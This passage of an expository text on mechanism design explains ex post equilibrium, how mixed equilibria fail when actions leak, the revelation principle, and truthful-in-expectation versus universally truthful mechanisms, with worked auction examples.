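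The usual auction, in which all bidders watch the same price and anyone may accept at any moment, is not leakage-proof if a coin toss settles ties. A fast bidder who sees Ben accept can accept in the same instant and win half the time. This makes waiting less risky for her, so she waits longer. The November 2025 version suggests that the seller keep the painting in a tie, so that she gains nothing by accepting when Ben does.

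Without leaks, a Dutch auction in which all bidders watch the same price is strategically equivalent to a first-price auction, since choosing the price at which to accept is the same as choosing a sealed bid. With leaks, the two auctions can have different outcomes. Suppose again that values run from $0 to $100, that Ann's is $70 and Ben's is $40, and that both plan to pay half their value. In the first-price auction, once Ben sends his bid of $20, Ann can read it and bid $21. In the Dutch auction, he does nothing she could see until the price falls to $20, and by then she has bought the painting for $35.

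## Mixed strategies: why an ex post equilibrium may not survive observed actions

An ex post equilibrium in mixed strategies can fail once a player sees another player's move. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies for $1, and Ann wins if the coins match. Neither has private information, so there is only one type profile, and the Nash equilibrium in which each plays heads with probability one half is also an ex post equilibrium.

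Ann can't regret her strategy after learning Ben's type, since there is nothing to learn. But if she sees his coin before she shows hers, she will match it and get $1 instead of an average of $0. Häfner and colleagues use this game to show that a mixed ex post equilibrium need not be leakage-proof.

The proof for pure strategies breaks at one step. Fix everyone's types, and let D(a) be what Ann gains by following her strategy instead of sending some other message m when Ben sends a. If Ben's type sends a with probability p(a), the ex post condition requires that

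the sum of p(a) × D(a) over all his messages is at least 0.

If Ben's strategy is pure, his type fixes his message and the sum has one term, so D(a) can't be negative for the message Ann sees. If he mixes, gains against one message can make up for losses against another. In matching pennies, let m be "show heads". Ann's half-and-half strategy does worse than heads by 1 when Ben shows heads and better by 1 when he shows tails. The average is zero, which satisfies the condition, but Ann would want to switch to heads if she saw Ben show heads. By seeing his coin, she learns the result of his randomisation, which she could not have learned from his type.

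### A rock-paper-scissors auction

The same thing can happen when players do have private information. Häfner and colleagues describe an auction in which Ann and Ben each value a painting at 1 with probability 4/5 and at 5 with probability 1/5, independently (say in thousands of dollars). They first play one round of rock-paper-scissors, which sets their priority. A bidder's priority w is 1 after a win, 0 after a loss and 1/2 after a tie. Then both report a value at the same time, and the seller applies these rules:

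| Reports | Who gets the painting | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1 | Each bidder with probability w | 1 |
| One reports 5, the other 1 | The bidder who reported 5 | 5 − 4w, using that bidder's w |
| Both report 5 | Each bidder with probability 1/4 + w/2 | 5 |

Suppose Ann's value is 5 and Ben reports 1. If she reports 5, she pays 5 − 4w and gains 4w. If she reports 1, she gets the painting with probability w at a price of 1, so she gains 4w on average. If Ben reports 5, she gains nothing with either report. If her value is 1, she gains nothing by reporting it, and reporting 5 can only cost her money. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal whatever the priorities are, so only the choice of sign remains.

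Let both bidders throw rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Against such an opponent every sign gives an average priority of 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium at each of the four type profiles:

- If both values are 1, both bidders gain nothing, and no sign or report would earn either of them more.
- If Ann's value is 5 and Ben's is 1, she gains 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average with any sign. Ben gains nothing and can't do better.
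- If Ann's value is 1 and Ben's is 5, the same holds with the names exchanged.
- If both values are 5, both gain nothing, whatever they throw and report.

The strategies are therefore an ex post equilibrium. Ann would throw the same way if she knew Ben's value.

Suppose Ann's value is 5 and she doesn't know Ben's. Priority is worth something to her only if his value is 1, so her expected gain is 4 × 4/5 × 1/2 = 8/5. If she sees his sign before she throws, she beats it, her priority is 1 and her expected gain doubles to 16/5. If Ben sees her sign first and always beats it, she gains nothing.

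When Ben's value is 1, he has no reason to beat Ann, since he gains nothing from priority. Häfner and colleagues assume he does so anyway, which is consistent with equilibrium because he loses nothing either. They built the example to show that an auction can be efficient and earn the seller the same average revenue, 1.8, regardless of who sees whose sign, even though the leak changes each bidder's payoff. The constant revenue depends on their assumption about the low-value bidder. If Ann sees Ben's sign but uses it only when her value is 5, she pays 1 instead of 3 on average when her value is high and his is low. Ben still pays 3 on average in the reverse case, so the seller's expected revenue falls from 1.8 to 1.48.

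### What a mixed equilibrium needs in order to survive

In a game where everyone acts once and at the same time, the sequential posterior condition of Häfner and colleagues requires that every message a player's type might send remain a best reply after each combination of messages the others might send, given what those messages reveal about their types. A player who still randomizes after seeing the others' messages must be indifferent among the messages her lottery could select, because if one were better than another, she would choose it.

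Some mixed equilibria meet this requirement. Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for a painting in a second-price auction, and their values are multiples of $10 from $10 to $90. Ben may bid only multiples of $10, and Ann may bid only amounts that end in 5. Ben bids his value, and Ann tosses a coin to choose between the two bids nearest hers. If her value is $70, she bids $65 or $75. The choice matters only if Ben bids $70, and then she gains nothing either way, because she either loses or pays $70 for a painting worth $70 to her. She would therefore still be willing to toss the coin after seeing Ben's bid, and he would still do best by bidding his value after seeing hers.

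With private values, Ben's type doesn't affect Ann's payoff, so the requirement is that each message she might send is a best reply to every message he might send. Once the seller deletes the messages that nobody uses, this means her strategy is dominant. So if every combination of types can occur, a mixed ex post equilibrium of a one-round game with private values survives leaks exactly when its strategies are dominant in the pruned game. Pure ex post equilibria always meet this condition, by Nisan's result about unused actions, but mixed ones may not.

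An ex post equilibrium in mixed strategies still does not depend on beliefs about types. Izmalkov (2005), in *Bayesian-Nash games*, defines ex post equilibrium for mixed strategies and calls it distribution-free. In the rock-paper-scissors auction, throwing each sign with equal probability would still be an equilibrium if the chance of a high value were 9/10 instead of 1/5, or if the bidders disagreed about it. But the bidders do have to be right about each other's lotteries. If Ben throws rock 40% of the time and the other signs 30% each, a high-value Ann gets an average priority of 0.55 by always throwing paper, so she will no longer mix.

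When values are interdependent, however, whether a mixed ex post equilibrium survives observed actions can depend on beliefs about types. Suppose Ann and Ben each look at a private card, which is red or black, and then play matching pennies. If the cards have the same colour, Ann wins when the coins match, and if the colours differ, she wins when the coins differ. Each pair of cards gives ordinary matching pennies, possibly with the winning combinations swapped, so it is an ex post equilibrium for both players to show heads with probability one half, however likely each colour is.

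Suppose Ann holds a red card and sees Ben show heads. She should show heads if his card is red and tails if it is black. If the two colours are equally likely, either choice wins half the time, so seeing his coin doesn't help her and the equilibrium survives. If 60% of cards are red, she shows heads and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the equilibrium doesn't survive. Even with equally likely colours, the equilibrium survives a leak of the cards or a leak of the coins but not both, because Ann always wins if she sees both Ben's card and his coin.

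### Mixing in dominant strategies

Mixed dominant strategies don't have this weakness, because every pure strategy they might pick is itself dominant. Jarman and Meisner (2017), in *Deterministic Mechanisms, the Revelation Principle, and Ex-Post Constraints*, give a short proof. For any fixed actions of the others, the payoff from the mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from the actions it mixes over. If one of these actions did worse than the average, another would do better, and the player could gain by always choosing that one. The mixed strategy would then not be a best reply, so it could not be dominant. Every action in the mix therefore gives the same payoff as the mixed strategy, whatever the others do, and is dominant too.

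Ann's coin toss between $65 and $75 is an example. The proof also shows why some definitions of dominance exclude mixed strategies. If a dominant strategy must do strictly better than every alternative in at least one case, a mixed strategy can't qualify, because it never does better than the actions it mixes over.

Izmalkov points out that if everybody plays a mixed dominant strategy, replacing each lottery by any action it might pick gives an equilibrium in pure dominant strategies. This need not be true of ex post equilibria. In matching pennies, for example, none of the four possible pairs of actions is an equilibrium.

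In the rock-paper-scissors auction, only some selections are ex post equilibria. If both bidders always throw rock, a high-value Ann would rather throw paper. But suppose both throw rock when their value is 1 and paper when it is 5. A high-value bidder then beats a low-value rival, who doesn't care about losing, and priority is worthless between two bidders of the same value. These strategies are an ex post equilibrium, and because they are pure, it holds even if one bidder sees the other's sign. If Ann sees Ben throw paper, she learns that his value is 5, and then her own sign doesn't matter to her. In the mixed equilibrium, she would learn nothing about his value from seeing him throw paper.

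The change lowers the seller's expected revenue from 1.8 to 1.16, because a high-value bidder facing a low-value rival now always has priority and pays 1.

### Games with no ex post equilibrium

Every game with known payoffs and finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Mixed strategies do not guarantee an ex post equilibrium, however.

In a game from Kalai, Ann prefers one of two computers, I or M, and only she knows which. She gets 1 if she buys the one she prefers and 0 otherwise, so she buys it whatever Ben does. Ben gets 1 if he buys the same computer as Ann and 0 otherwise. In an ex post equilibrium, his strategy would have to be a best reply both when Ann prefers I and when she prefers M. If he buys I with probability q, his expected payoff is q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, while a best reply would get him 1 in each.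 No q gives him 1 in both cases, so the game has no ex post equilibrium.

Mixing doesn't help because Ben needs to know Ann's type, not to keep her guessing. If he thinks the two types equally likely, tossing a coin is a best reply, and this gives a Nash equilibrium of the game with those beliefs. But he would stop tossing the coin if he learned her type, or even if he came to think one type more likely.

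The chapter *Pre-Bayesian Games* gives an example in which both players have private information. One type of player 1 always does better with action D, and the other with action C. Player 2 wants to match player 1's action. One type of player 2 gets 2 for matching on C and 1 for matching on D, and the other type gets the reverse. Each of the four type profiles has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which player 2 matches player 1's action. Player 2 can't match at every profile with a strategy that depends only on his own type, so there is no ex post equilibrium, pure or mixed.

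The chapter then introduces the safety-level equilibrium, in which each player maximises the lowest payoff he or she could get over all the types the others might have. By a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz, every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In the example, the type of player 2 who prefers matching on C should choose C with probability 1/3. His expected payoff is then 2 × 1/3 if player 1 chooses C and 1 × 2/3 if player 1 chooses D, so it is 2/3 either way. As in an ex post equilibrium, he needs no beliefs about player 1's type, but he will regret his caution once he learns it.

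### Large games

In a small game, a player can gain a lot from seeing a rival's move. As the number of players grows, this gain often shrinks, and mixed equilibria nearly survive the observation of actions. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, illustrate this with a game set in a pandemic. Each person either stays at home and gets h, or goes out and gets 1 − p, where p is the proportion of the others who are out. If h = 0.4, everyone going out with probability 0.6 is an equilibrium, because both choices are then worth 0.4 on average.

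With two players, this equilibrium is as fragile as the one in matching pennies. If Ann sees Ben stay at home, she should go out and get 1. If she sees him go out, she should stay at home. With 100 other players, the proportion who go out typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.05, and with 10,000 it differs by about 0.005. After seeing what everybody has done, a player can gain no more than this difference by changing her action.

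Gradwohl and Kalai call a strategy profile (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability that somebody could gain more than ε by changing their action afterwards is at most ρ. For a fixed ε, the probability falls exponentially with the number of players. (Their approximate formula has ε in the exponent where the standard bounds have its square, so it makes the decline look much faster than it is when ε is small.)

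In this literature, "ex post Nash" means that no player has regrets after seeing both the others' types and their actions. This is stronger than ex post equilibrium, and the half-and-half equilibrium of matching pennies lacks it. Kalai's *Structural Robustness of Large Games* lists Crémer and McLean's 1985 paper and Green and Laffont's 1987 paper among the early examples of this usage. The distinction made no difference in Crémer and McLean's auctions, because the bidders reported their types and did not mix.

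Kalai's main theorem in *Large Robust Games* also allows players to have private information. Players and games may differ in many ways, but types must be independent, there must be finitely many possible types and actions, and each player's payoff must depend continuously on the proportions of other players with each type and action. For any ε, there are constants A and B, with B < 1, such that in every equilibrium of every such game with at least m players, the probability that some player could gain more than ε by revising their action is at most A × B^m.

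One of his examples has types but no mixing. Each player is equally likely to prefer computer I or computer M. A player gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the proportion of the other players who make the same choice. Everybody choosing their favourite is an equilibrium. With two players, Ann would switch if she saw Ben choose the other computer, since switching would give her 0.9 instead of 0.1. With more players, she would switch only if fewer than four ninths of the others had chosen her favourite, which has a probability of about 14% with 100 other players and about 0.02% with 1,000.

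Under exact stability, players who never regret their choice after learning everything also never regret it after learning only a part. Approximate stability doesn't carry over in this way, because players who would seldom regret their choice after learning everything may regret it more often after learning only a part. Kalai's example is a parent who doesn't insure a child's car. Accidents are rare, so full information would rarely cause the parent serious regret, but the parent may worry every evening the child is late coming home.

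Kalai proves that when there are many players, partial information is unlikely to let any of them gain much by changing their action. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that anyone could gain more than ε after learning everything is at most ρ. If a piece of partial information lets a player gain more than ε + ζ on average, then given that information, the probability that the player could gain more than ε after learning everything must exceed ζ. Such information therefore reaches that player with probability at most ρ/ζ. With n players, the probability that it reaches anyone is at most nρ/ζ, which still goes to zero as n grows because ρ falls exponentially with n.

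An equilibrium may not survive observed actions even when there are many players. Suppose Ann, the expert, has a million followers who each want to buy the same computer as she does and who each choose by tossing a coin. The followers' choices average out, but each follower cares only about matching Ann, so any follower who sees her purchase will copy it. Kalai's continuity condition excludes this game because one person's action can change everyone else's payoff by the full amount at stake. Gradwohl and Kalai report a weaker result, by Gradwohl and Reingold, for games that fail the condition. If types are independent and a player sees only a small random sample of the others, she probably has little to gain from changing her action. Here, the sample would probably not include Ann.

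Correlated types can have the same effect. In another of Gradwohl and Kalai's examples, two thirds of the players learn whether that evening's television programme is good before they choose whether to go out, and they go out only if it is bad. The rest don't care about television and want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. About two thirds of the population therefore make the same choice. A player from the remaining third will regret going out if the programme is bad and regret staying at home if it is good, however large the population is.

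Khan, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games*, study games with a continuum of players, so that no single player affects the distribution of actions. There is no private information, and each player's payoff depends on his or her own action and on that distribution. They prove that a mixed strategy profile is an equilibrium if and only if, with probability 1, the actions drawn are a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so that no player regrets his or her action. By an exact version of the law of large numbers, the actual distribution of actions is the same as the one players expected. In equilibrium, each action a player might draw is a best reply to the expected distribution, so it is also a best reply to the actual one.

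The "if" part doesn't carry over neatly to large finite games. Khan and colleagues cite an example by Cartwright and Wooders in which the strategies almost always lead to actions that nobody much regrets, but are not even approximately an equilibrium.

Their example is a rebellion in which attacking the regime gives a payoff of (1 − c)(s − θ), where s is the proportion of the population that attacks, θ is the strength of the regime and c is a cost. Staying out gives a payoff of zero. If θ = 0.3 and each member of a continuum attacks with probability 0.3, exactly 30% attack, so both choices give zero and nobody has any regrets.

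In a population of 1,000, 310 people might happen to attack. If c = 1/2, a person who stayed out could gain only about 0.005 by joining them, so the equilibrium is approximately ex post Nash in the sense used for large games. The other 689 people who stayed out have the same small incentive to join. If all 690 joined, each would gain 0.35, but the ex post Nash property does not cover joint deviations.

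## Randomisation by the players and randomisation by the mechanism

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben could let a referee toss both coins and pay the winner instead of choosing sides themselves. Each still wins half the time, but neither can gain by peeking at the other's coin. The revelation principle generalises this step by turning any ex post equilibrium, pure or mixed, into truthful reporting in a direct mechanism. If the players were randomising, the designer must randomise for them.

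### The revelation principle

Any mechanism with an ex post equilibrium σ has a corresponding direct mechanism. Participants report their types, and the designer chooses each participant's message by following σ for the reported type, then applies the original rules to these messages. If σ calls for randomisation, the designer randomises on the participant's behalf.

Suppose the others report truthfully, and participant i has type θ_i but reports r_i. The designer plays σ_i(r_i) on i's behalf, so i's payoff is

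U_i(σ_i(r_i), σ_-i(θ_-i); θ).

This is an average of U_i(m_i, σ_-i(θ_-i); θ) over the messages m_i that type r_i might send. Participant i could have sent any of those messages in the original game. Because σ is an ex post equilibrium, none of them would have earned i more than following σ_i(θ_i), which is what the designer does on i's behalf after a truthful report. The average can't be higher either, so i has no reason to lie. The argument applies to each type profile separately, so it doesn't depend on beliefs, and it works for both private and interdependent values.

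The principle helps prove that no mechanism can achieve a given goal. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) studies bidders who know only a range that contains their value. Suppose the possible ranges are $0 to $2, $1 to $3, $2 to $4 and so on. In a direct mechanism, each bidder reports a range, and reporting the true range must be best whichever value in it is the bidder's actual value.

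With the other bidders' reports fixed, a report that gives a bidder a chance p of winning and an average payment t is worth vp − t at value v. The ranges $0 to $2 and $1 to $3 both contain the values $1 and $2, so neither report may be worth more than the other at these values. Two reports can be worth the same at two different values only if they have the same p and t. The next pair of ranges overlaps in the same way, and so on, so a bidder's report never affects his or her chance of winning. If ten bidders all report $0 to $2, at least one of them has at most a 10% chance of winning. That bidder's chance would still be at most 10% if he or she reported $1,000 to $1,002 instead. By the revelation principle, ex post equilibria of more elaborate mechanisms can do no better.

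The revelation principle reproduces only one equilibrium, and the direct mechanism may have others that the original lacked. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example with two participants, each of type 0 or 1. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both lying, which the designer likes less. The designer can add a third message that always gives a higher payoff than lying, but a lower payoff than telling the truth once nobody lies. Only the truthful equilibrium then remains, but the mechanism is no longer direct, because it has three messages for two types.

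Whitmeyer proves that a designer can safely restrict herself to direct mechanisms in every setting only if she assumes that participants will play the equilibrium she likes best. She does not need this assumption if values are private, types are independent, payoffs are additive in money and she can set any payments. She can then come as close as she likes to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful.

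### What the direct mechanism hides

If the players use pure strategies and the original mechanism is deterministic, the direct mechanism is also deterministic. If the players mix, the direct mechanism is stochastic and assigns a lottery over outcomes to each combination of reports.

In the direct version of matching pennies, each player has only one type and so only one possible report, and the referee runs a fixed lottery. Truth-telling is therefore trivially optimal, and the mechanism is even strategy-proof. In the original game, however, Ann would abandon her strategy if she saw Ben's coin. This weakness does not appear in the direct mechanism because Ben no longer makes a move that Ann could see.

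The rock-paper-scissors auction changes in the same way. The bidders report a value of 1 or 5, and the seller's computer randomly picks a sign for each of them. A bidder who reports 5 against a report of 1 pays 5, 3 or 1, each with probability one third. Reporting truthfully is optimal on average, whichever value the other bidder reports. In the original auction, by contrast, a high-value bidder could double her expected gain by seeing her rival's sign. Whether an equilibrium still holds when information leaks therefore depends on the game the participants actually play, and can't be determined from its direct version.

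Randomisation by the designer can't always be replaced with randomisation by the players. With pure strategies, every message in use is sent by some type, so sending it has the same effect as reporting that type. With mixed strategies, if the designer randomises, a false report gets Ann another type's whole lottery over messages. If the players randomise, she can instead send whichever message in that lottery she likes best.

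In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) encountered this problem when they studied designers who don't know how common each type is and must learn it from the messages they receive. A shopkeeper who posts a price learns only how many customers will pay it, but truthful reports in a direct mechanism would reveal the whole distribution of values. Feng and Liu add a filter that blurs the reports in the direct mechanism before the designer sees them. They prove that every mechanism with an ex post equilibrium has the same outcomes and gives the designer the same information as some truthful direct mechanism with a filter. The converse holds if the filter is deterministic, but not always if it is random.

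In their counterexample, a single participant has a type between 0 and 3 and gets 1 if the outcome equals the type and 0 otherwise. The designer sees only the outcome.

| Reported type | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| 2 | 0 or 2, with equal probability |
| 3 | 1 or 2, with equal probability |
| Any other | 0 |

Type 1 gets the outcome it wants half the time, and no other report would make that outcome more likely. Truthful reporting is also optimal for the other types. But if the participant could choose among the messages "0", "1" and "2", each leading to the outcome it names, type 1 would always send "1".

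A different set of messages would not help. Suppose some game gives these outcomes in equilibrium. Type 0 must send messages that lead to outcome 0 for certain. No message can give type 1 its outcome more than half the time, since type 1 would then always send it. So every message type 1 sends must give it that outcome exactly half the time, and the same is true of type 2. Neither type sends a message that leads to outcome 0 for certain. The designer could therefore distinguish a population split equally between types 0 and 3 from one split equally between types 1 and 2, which she couldn't do with the filter because both populations produce outcome 0 half the time and outcomes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each.

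### Designers who cannot toss coins

A designer may be unable to randomise credibly because, as Jarman and Meisner point out, somebody might manipulate the random device, and the participants have to believe in its odds. Strausz (2003), in *Deterministic mechanisms and the revelation principle*, showed that the revelation principle fails if designers may use only deterministic mechanisms. Matching pennies, for example, has deterministic rules, but its equilibrium produces a lottery. A deterministic direct mechanism with one possible report per player cannot reproduce that lottery, because it must pick the same winner every time.

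Strausz found that this failure doesn't make the designer worse off when there is only one participant. She randomises only among messages that she finds equally good, so the designer can pick the one he likes best for each type and build it into a direct mechanism.

With two participants, a designer restricted to deterministic direct mechanisms may do worse. Suppose a gallery earns 1 if Ann and Ben exhibit together, which both must agree to. One room is worth 3 to the artist who gets it, the other is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0. The gallery can't pay compensation. It asks each artist to show one side of a coin and gives the good room to Ann if the sides match and to Ben otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose sides at random, expect a payoff of 1 and agree to exhibit. In a deterministic direct mechanism, the gallery would have to assign the rooms in advance, and the artist with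 the bad room would refuse.

Jarman and Meisner show that a designer who maximises an average payoff loses nothing if the participants have dominant strategies and all other constraints, such as willingness to take part, hold whatever the other participants do. The gallery's game meets neither condition.

The result holds because every action in a mixed dominant strategy is dominant. The mixed strategy is therefore equivalent to a random choice among plans that assign a dominant action to each type. The designer's expected payoff is an average over the combinations of plans, so some combination gives her at least that much. She can build this combination into a deterministic direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is dominant. The constraints still hold because each outcome was already possible in the original mechanism.

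(Jarman and Meisner's own proof picks the designer's favourite actions separately for each combination of types, and concludes that she does at least as well at every combination. This claim is too strong. Ann's report could then affect which of Ben's equally good actions the designer uses, and Ann might lie to influence that choice.)

A designer who can randomise may do better than one who can't, even with a single participant. In Strausz (2004), *Deterministic versus Stochastic Mechanisms in Principal–Agent Models*, an employer faces one of two equally likely types of worker. Doing x units of work costs type 1 x², and it costs type 2 x²/2 up to x = 2 and 2x − 2 beyond that. The employer gains 10x from type 1's work and x from type 2's. Her best deterministic offer is the same for both types, 2.75 units of work for a wage of about 7.56, and it gives her an average profit of about 7.56.

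The employer can do slightly better by offering type 2 a wage of about 7.44 and tossing a coin to decide whether he does 2 units or 3⅓. Type 2 doesn't mind the risk because his costs are linear over this range. Type 1's costs rise at an increasing rate, so the gamble would cost him about 7.56 on average, more than the wage, and he prefers his own contract. The employer's average profit rises to about 7.58. But if type 1 knew that the coin would give 2 units, he would claim to be type 2 and gain about 3.44 instead of nothing.

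### Truthful in expectation and universally truthful

The same problem arises in a simple sale. A buyer values an object at 1 or 2 and reports "low" or "high". The seller then tosses a coin. A buyer who reports "high" always gets the object, at a price of 0 on tails and 2 on heads. A buyer who reports "low" gets it only on tails, at a price of 1.

| Buyer's value | Report | Gain on tails | Gain on heads | Average |
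|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | high (true) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | low | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | low (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | high | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Reporting truthfully is optimal on average for both types. But a low type who knows that the coin has landed tails will report "high" and get the object for free.

Computer scientists call a mechanism truthful in expectation if reporting truthfully maximises each participant's expected payoff over the mechanism's coin tosses, whatever the others report. It is universally truthful if reporting truthfully is best for every result of the tosses. A universally truthful mechanism is therefore a lottery over deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms.

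Here the seller can make the sale universally truthful by charging 1 whenever the buyer gets the object. A low type who lies on heads then pays 1 for something worth 1 and gains nothing. This changes neither the buyer's chances of getting the object nor the average payments.

The distinction comes from algorithmic mechanism design, which studies mechanisms that must also be quick to compute. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) introduced the field and, according to *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009), also showed that universally truthful mechanisms can do better than deterministic ones. *Truthful Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, 2005) described its mechanisms as incentive compatible "in the universal sense" and contrasted this with earlier work on the weaker notion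 of incentive compatibility "in expectation".

Dobzinski and Dughmi first proved that the weaker notion allows more when computing time is limited. Their seller has many identical items, and finding the most valuable way to divide them among the bidders may take too long. Their mechanism attaches to each division a small chance that the seller will cancel it and give nobody anything, with a lower chance for simpler divisions, such as those that hand out items in large round lots. With suitable cancellation chances, the division with the highest expected value is quick to find. Each bidder pays the loss they cause the others, which makes telling the truth optimal on average. The expected total value can come as close to the maximum as the seller likes. But bidders who knew in advance that the seller wouldn't cancel might lie to get a more complicated division.

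For a close variant of this problem, Dobzinski and Dughmi prove that no universally truthful mechanism can guarantee appreciably more than half of the maximum value unless the amount of communication grows exponentially.

The two notions can differ even with unlimited computing power. With a single buyer and a single object, the seller can always replace a lottery with a random price. With several bidders, the seller must coordinate the random prices so that two bidders never accept at once. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) shows that such coordination is always possible for one object and two bidders, and for any number of bidders who each have only two possible values. It is not always possible for three bidders with three values each.

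Designers sometimes give up universal truthfulness on purpose. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) does this to divide indivisible goods fairly. It starts from a universally truthful mechanism that may produce lopsided results, such as a coin toss that gives one heir both of two paintings. It then calculates each participant's chance of getting each item and looks for another lottery with the same chances that draws only fair allocations, such as one painting each. If participants value a set of items at the sum of the items' values, only these chances matter to their expected payoffs. Truthful reporting therefore remains optimal on average, though not necessarily for every draw.

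### Participants who do not simply average

Truthfulness in expectation depends on bidders' attitudes to risk. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) advises relying on it only when bidders are known to be risk-neutral. Suppose the seller in the coin-toss sale raises the high type's price on heads from 2 to 3. A high type now gains 2 or loses 1 if she tells the truth, and gains 1 or nothing if she lies. Both options average 0.5, so telling the truth is still optimal for a risk-neutral buyer, but a risk-averse buyer would lie.

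According to *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012), designers can repair any such mechanism without changing who gets what. One way is to set the payments so that a truthful participant is certain to get their average payoff. In the example, a high type pays 1.5 on both heads and tails and always gains 0.5. If she lies, she faces a gamble that is worth no more on average, so a risk-averse buyer tells the truth, but a buyer who enjoys risk would still lie.

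The proof of the revelation principle assumes that the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its parts. It therefore holds for risk-averse people who maximise expected utility. Phade and Anantharam (2021) drop the averaging assumption in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, describes people who give too much weight to some probabilities and too little to others.

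Suppose Ann treats a 25% chance as if it were 29%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 75% chance as 57%. In a game, one message gets her $42 for certain and another gets her a 50% chance of $100. She values both at $42, so she is willing to toss a coin between them. Suppose she does so in equilibrium, and that another type of hers always sends the first message.

In the direct mechanism, a truthful report gives her $100 with probability 25%, $42 with probability 50% and nothing with probability 25%. She puts a weight of 0.57 on the 75% chance of at least $42 and 0.29 on the 25% chance of $58 more, so she values this lottery at 0.57 × 42 + 0.29 × 58 = 40.76 dollars. She would rather report the other type and get $42 for certain, so the revelation principle fails.

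Phade and Anantharam give a two-player example in which the principle fails for equilibria based on beliefs. They recover a version of it by letting the designer send each participant a private random message before anyone reports. The outcome then depends on both the messages and the reports, and reporting truthfully is optimal whatever message a participant receives. Ann, for example, would learn the result of the coin toss before reporting. She would then be choosing between two options she values at $42 each, and would have no reason to lie.

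They also show that a strategy can be best against everything the others might do without being best against every belief about what they will do. For people who maximise expected utility, the two conditions are equivalent. In a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism with private values, truthful reporting meets both conditions if each outcome is certain once the reports are in. Truth then does at least as well as any other report, whatever the others report, and cumulative prospect theory never favours an option that is worse in some cases and better in none. The same reasoning applies to universally truthful mechanisms, in which truth is best however the mechanism's coin tosses turn out.

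## Bayesian incentive compatibility and the role of beliefs

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be best only on average, given each participant's beliefs about the others. Let p_i(θ_-i | θ_i) be the probability that participant i, when his or her type is θ_i, assigns to the others having types θ_-i. A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if

the sum over θ_-i of p_i(θ_-i | θ_i) × [u_i(q(θ_i, θ_-i); θ) − t_i(θ_i, θ_-i)]

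is at least as large as

the sum over θ_-i of p_i(θ_-i | θ_i) × [u_i(q(θ_i', θ_-i); θ) − t_i(θ_i', θ_-i)]

for every participant i, every true type θ_i and every alternative report θ_i'.

The probabilities are the same in both sums, because a lie changes Ann's report but not what she believes. When Ann and Ben can each value the painting at $40, $70 or $100, Bayesian incentive compatibility requires six inequalities for Ann, one for each combination of true value and lie. Ex-post incentive compatibility requires 18, because those six comparisons must hold separately for each of Ben's three possible values.

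If truthful reporting is best at every θ_-i, it is also best on average. Ex-post incentive compatibility therefore implies Bayesian incentive compatibility for all beliefs, whether values are private or interdependent and types are independent or correlated. Bayesian incentive compatibility under a particular belief does not imply ex-post incentive compatibility, as the first-price auction shows. With a single participant, the two conditions coincide because there are no other types to have beliefs about.

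Strategy-proofness implies ex-post incentive compatibility. The two are equivalent with private values, but ex post strategy-proofness is strictly stronger with interdependent values, as the garden mechanism shows.

### Every belief at once

A designer who doesn't know what the participants believe might want a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible under every belief they could hold. If the outcome rule and the payments can't depend on those beliefs, this requirement is equivalent to ex-post incentive compatibility.

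Averaging the ex-post inequalities over any belief gives the Bayesian condition, so ex-post incentive compatibility implies Bayesian incentive compatibility under every belief. Conversely, suppose that the ex-post inequality fails for participant i at some combination of types, so that type θ_i would gain by reporting θ_i' when the others' types are θ_-i. If type θ_i is certain that the others' types are θ_-i, each sum in the Bayesian condition has only one term, and the condition becomes the inequality that fails. So the mechanism isn't Bayesian incentive compatible under this belief.

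Ann can gain from lying even if she isn't certain of Ben's value. Suppose her value is 0.8 in the direct version of the first-price auction. If she tells the truth, she gains 0.4 whenever Ben's value is below hers. Now suppose she thinks that his value is 0.4 with probability 70% and 0.6 otherwise. If she reports 0.42, she gains 0.59 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 0.413, so she lies. It doesn't help the designer much to know that the bidders share a common prior, meaning that they derive their beliefs from the same probability distribution, or that their types are independent. If the designer doesn't know which distribution they share, it might be one that gives Ben's value these odds.

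The private-values version of this result goes back to Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978). Economists already knew that nearly every way of making group decisions gives somebody, in some situation, a reason to misrepresent their information. This incentive can remain even when people don't know each other's preferences, because a lie that benefits someone at one combination of types also benefits them on average if they think that combination is likely enough.

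### Mechanisms that ask about beliefs

The equivalence assumes that the designer asks each agent i only for θ_i. She could also ask Ann what she believes about Ben and let the outcome depend on the answer. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, asked whether this lets her achieve anything under all beliefs that she couldn't achieve with an ex-post incentive compatible mechanism.

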